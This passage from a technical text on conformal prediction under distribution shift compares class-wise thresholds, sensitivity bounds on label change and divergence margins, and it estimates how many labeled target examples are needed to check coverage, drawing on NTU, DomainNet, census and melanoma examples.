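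Randomized rules and unlimited unlabeled data do not avoid this cost.

Han and colleagues also measured class coverage on several real and artificial shifts. Using unweighted source data and a 90% coverage target, they compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class. The NTU data are recordings of people performing 60 actions. Each cell gives overall coverage, coverage of the worst class, and the average number of labels per set.

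| Shift | Classes | Single threshold | Class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1%, 69.9%, 3.85 | 88.1%, 77.2%, 4.74 |
| NTU, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4%, 80.3%, 4.17 | 92.8%, 87.5%, 5.21 |
| NTU to a data set from another sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 0.0%, 0.72 | 49.4%, 0.1%, 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, noise added | 100 | 83.8%, 38.7%, 2.56 | 82.4%, 66.9%, 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 19.2%, 1.56 | 97.4%, 86.4%, 3.31 |
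| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 45.6%, 4.88 | 94.5%, 61.7%, 13.93 |

On Office-Home, overall coverage was well above the target, but the prediction sets missed the true label for four out of five examples of one class. Using separate thresholds for each class nearly fixed this, but did not help when the sensor changed. On DomainNet, separate thresholds improved coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage over the worst tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%.

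Weighting the inputs raised the coverage of many classes for new people in the NTU data, but some classes stayed below the target. In a simulation, Han and colleagues changed only how common each of 60 labels was, which also changes the distribution of the label given the input. Input weights lowered coverage of the worst class from 88.7% with a single unweighted threshold to 79.9%, while using a separate threshold for each class gave 89.2%. The class thresholds worked because the distribution of inputs within each class had not changed.

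### A bound on the change for every label

If the user can limit how much the labels may have changed, a larger threshold can restore the guarantee. Jin and colleagues let the density ratio w(x, y) depend on the label as well as the input, and assume that it lies between two known functions, ℓ(x) and u(x). With the calibration examples numbered by increasing score, the threshold is the k-th score for the smallest k that satisfies

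(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ + uₖ₊₁ + … + uₙ + u(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Each covered example gets the lowest weight in its interval and each missed example gets the highest, as in the interval methods for estimated weights. The intervals here represent a possible change in how labels depend on inputs, so only outside knowledge or target labels can narrow them, whereas more unlabeled data narrowed the intervals in the earlier methods.

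A simple assumption is that the probability of each label at any given input changes by a factor between 1/Γ and Γ. If w(x) is the ratio for the inputs, the bounds are ℓ(x) = w(x)/Γ and u(x) = Γw(x). Jin and colleagues derive these bounds for predicting how untreated patients would have fared under treatment, when an unrecorded variable changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ. The procedure in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), by Yin, Shi, Wang and Blei, is equivalent.

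To see the price, let F be the share of the ordinary calibration weight, with Γ = 1, at or below the threshold. In large samples the condition becomes

F/(1 − F) ≥ Γ² × (1 − α)/α.

At a 90% target, the odds on the right-hand side are 9 if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and 36 if it changes with Γ = 2. In the second case, F must be 36/37, or about 97.3%.

These weights are too pessimistic because a true density ratio must average one and they do not. Jin and colleagues also give a PAC version that avoids this problem by working with population averages. A change limited by Γ can multiply the miscoverage by at most Γ, so in large samples this version needs a level of only 1 − α/Γ, plus a margin for sampling error. The table shows both levels for a 90% target, with the increase in interval width if the prediction errors are normally distributed.

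| Γ | Level, marginal version | Extra width | Level, PAC version before its margin | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 21% | 93.3% | 11% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 34% | 95% | 19% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 52% | 96.7% | 29% |

In the example with two diagnostic standards, the broader definition makes melanoma about 3.3 times as likely (72/22) on borderline images. With Γ = 3.3, the PAC version allows about 3% miscoverage under the old standard, so the sets for borderline moles must contain both labels. The average set grows from 1 label to 1.4, and miscoverage is 1.2% under either definition. The extra labels were unnecessary if the clinic never changed its standard.

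Since unlabeled data cannot determine Γ, Jin and colleagues suggest reporting how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They applied this to a study of teaching students a growth mindset. For 7.2% of the students, the 90% prediction interval still indicated a benefit at Γ = 2. A hospital could similarly list the size of its prediction sets for several values of Γ and ask its doctors which values are plausible.

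### A margin added to the reweighted threshold

No finite Γ is large enough if a diagnosis that never occurred at some input becomes possible there. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) instead limits the divergence between the old and new label distributions at each input to at most ρ. Its method reweights the calibration examples for the change in inputs as usual, then takes the weighted quantile at a higher level.

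Let g(β) be the lowest coverage that sets with coverage β could have after a label change of size ρ. The adjusted level is the largest β for which g(β) ≤ 1 − α. If total variation distance measures the change, g(β) is β − ρ and

adjusted level = 1 − α + ρ, for ρ ≤ α.

If no label distribution has moved by more than 5 percentage points, a 90% target thus requires the 95% weighted quantile, and intervals with normal errors become 19% wider. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, the adjusted level is the β above 1 − α that solves

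(1 − α) log((1 − α)/β) + α log(α/(1 − β)) = ρ.

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, β is 93.7%.

The proof has three steps.

1. At a given input, suppose the set contains the label with probability b under the old relation and a under the new one. Recording only whether the set contains the label cannot increase the divergence, so a is at least g(b).
2. The function g is convex, so the average of g(b) over inputs and calibration samples is at least g of the average of b.
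3. Weighted conformal prediction at the adjusted level β makes the average of b at least β. Coverage under the new relation is therefore at least g(β), which is 1 − α.

If the weights are estimated, errors in them add the usual loss multiplied by the slope of g. The slope is 1 for total variation distance and about 1.25 in the Kullback–Leibler example.

The size of the prediction sets depends on how the change in labels is measured. Under the broader definition of melanoma, the label distribution on borderline images moves by 50 percentage points. With a total variation bound of ρ = 0.5, the sets would have to contain every label, whereas with Γ = 3.3 they contained 1.4 labels on average. On clear images, ρ = 0.5 would let the miss rate rise from 2% to 52%, while Γ = 3.3 limits it to about 6.5%.

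Ai and Ren tested their method on simulated data with 50 inputs and a label change of ρ = 0.01. The change made prediction errors 1.59 times as common beyond 1.86 standard deviations and slightly rarer below that. With perfect weights and a perfect model, 90% intervals would extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side and cover only 86.4% of the new labels. The adjusted level widens them by 13%, to 1.86 standard deviations on either side, which restores 90% coverage. In the simulation, weighted conformal prediction covered less than 90% of the labels, while the adjusted method came very close to 90% at the correct ρ.

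An older method by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues uses a single bound on the divergence caused by changes in inputs and labels together. It often gave infinite intervals because the bound must also cover the change in inputs. In the simulation's largest shift, the means of two inputs each move by 0.8 standard deviations, which alone adds 0.64 to the divergence. The required quantile level is then above 99.99%, which is too high for 1,000 calibration examples to give a finite interval.

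### Natural data

Ai and Ren also predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using census data from New York for calibration and from South Dakota for testing. Earlier research had found that both the inputs and their relation to income differ between the two states. Weighting improved coverage but left it below the 80% target. Adding the margin brought coverage up to the target for a wide range of ρ. The result was the same for a study of how willing people are to share headlines about COVID-19 and its replication. The original study had 856 participants, 811 with complete records, and the replication had 1,583.

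A change in the relation between inputs and labels may also have contributed to the shortfalls on the camera-trap photographs and in the South African HIV study, but neither comparison separates its effect from that of errors in the fitted models.

Weighting can also work well on medical data. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 93.3% coverage on test patients from the GBSG breast cancer data. That figure includes only patients with a fully observed survival time, so coverage for the others is unknown.

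### What a small labeled sample adds

Suppose doctors diagnose 50 randomly chosen images from the new clinic, and the hospital suspends the prediction sets if they miss 10 or more of these diagnoses. If the true miscoverage is 10%, the probability of a false alarm is

Σᵢ₌₁₀⁵⁰ (50 choose i) 0.1ⁱ 0.9⁵⁰⁻ⁱ = 2.5%.

If the clinic uses the broader definition of melanoma and miscoverage is 30%, the probability of an alarm is 96%. At a miscoverage of 15%, the probability is only 21%. Checking 100 labels and setting the alarm at 16 misses would raise it to 43%.

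The absence of an alarm does not show that the sets' miscoverage is acceptably low. To conclude with 95% confidence that miscoverage is at most 10%, the hospital would need to see at most one miss among the 50. Even sets with a true miscoverage of 5% would pass that test only 28% of the time.

The same labels can help identify the cause. About 20 of the 50 images show borderline moles. The prediction sets would miss 4 or 5 of these diagnoses under the old standard and 14 or 15 under the broader definition. If the miss rates within each type of image match those in the source data, the weights are the more likely cause.

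Ai and Ren suggest using labeled target data to estimate ρ. With total variation distance, an estimate 3 percentage points too low lowers coverage by at most 3 points. But ρ has to bound the change at every input, which is very hard to establish from a small sample. If there are enough target labels, it is simpler to calibrate on them directly.

Coverage guarantees for every class need many more labels. Han and colleagues apply the binomial counting rule to each of K classes, with a failure probability of δ/(2K) per class. A class gets a finite threshold only if it has m labeled target examples with

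(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a finite threshold requires 54 examples per class with seven skin diagnoses and 74 with the 60 NTU actions. If a diagnosis makes up 2% of cases, doctors would have to label about 2,700 random images to find 54 examples of it. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew 31,395 random labels, enough for 91 per class if all classes were equally common. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were infinite.

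Finite thresholds can still give large sets. Bringing every class's coverage to within ε above the target requires a number of labels per class proportional to log(K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. On the NTU data with new people, sets from 99 labels per class were 2.9 times as large as those from ordinary conformal thresholds, which used the same labels but lack the simultaneous guarantee. With only 19 target labels per class, even the ordinary thresholds did worse than the old source thresholds. They averaged 75.7% coverage in the worst tenth of classes with 7.0 labels per set, while the source thresholds averaged 79.3% with 4.6. The target labels gave better coverage only from about 42 per class.
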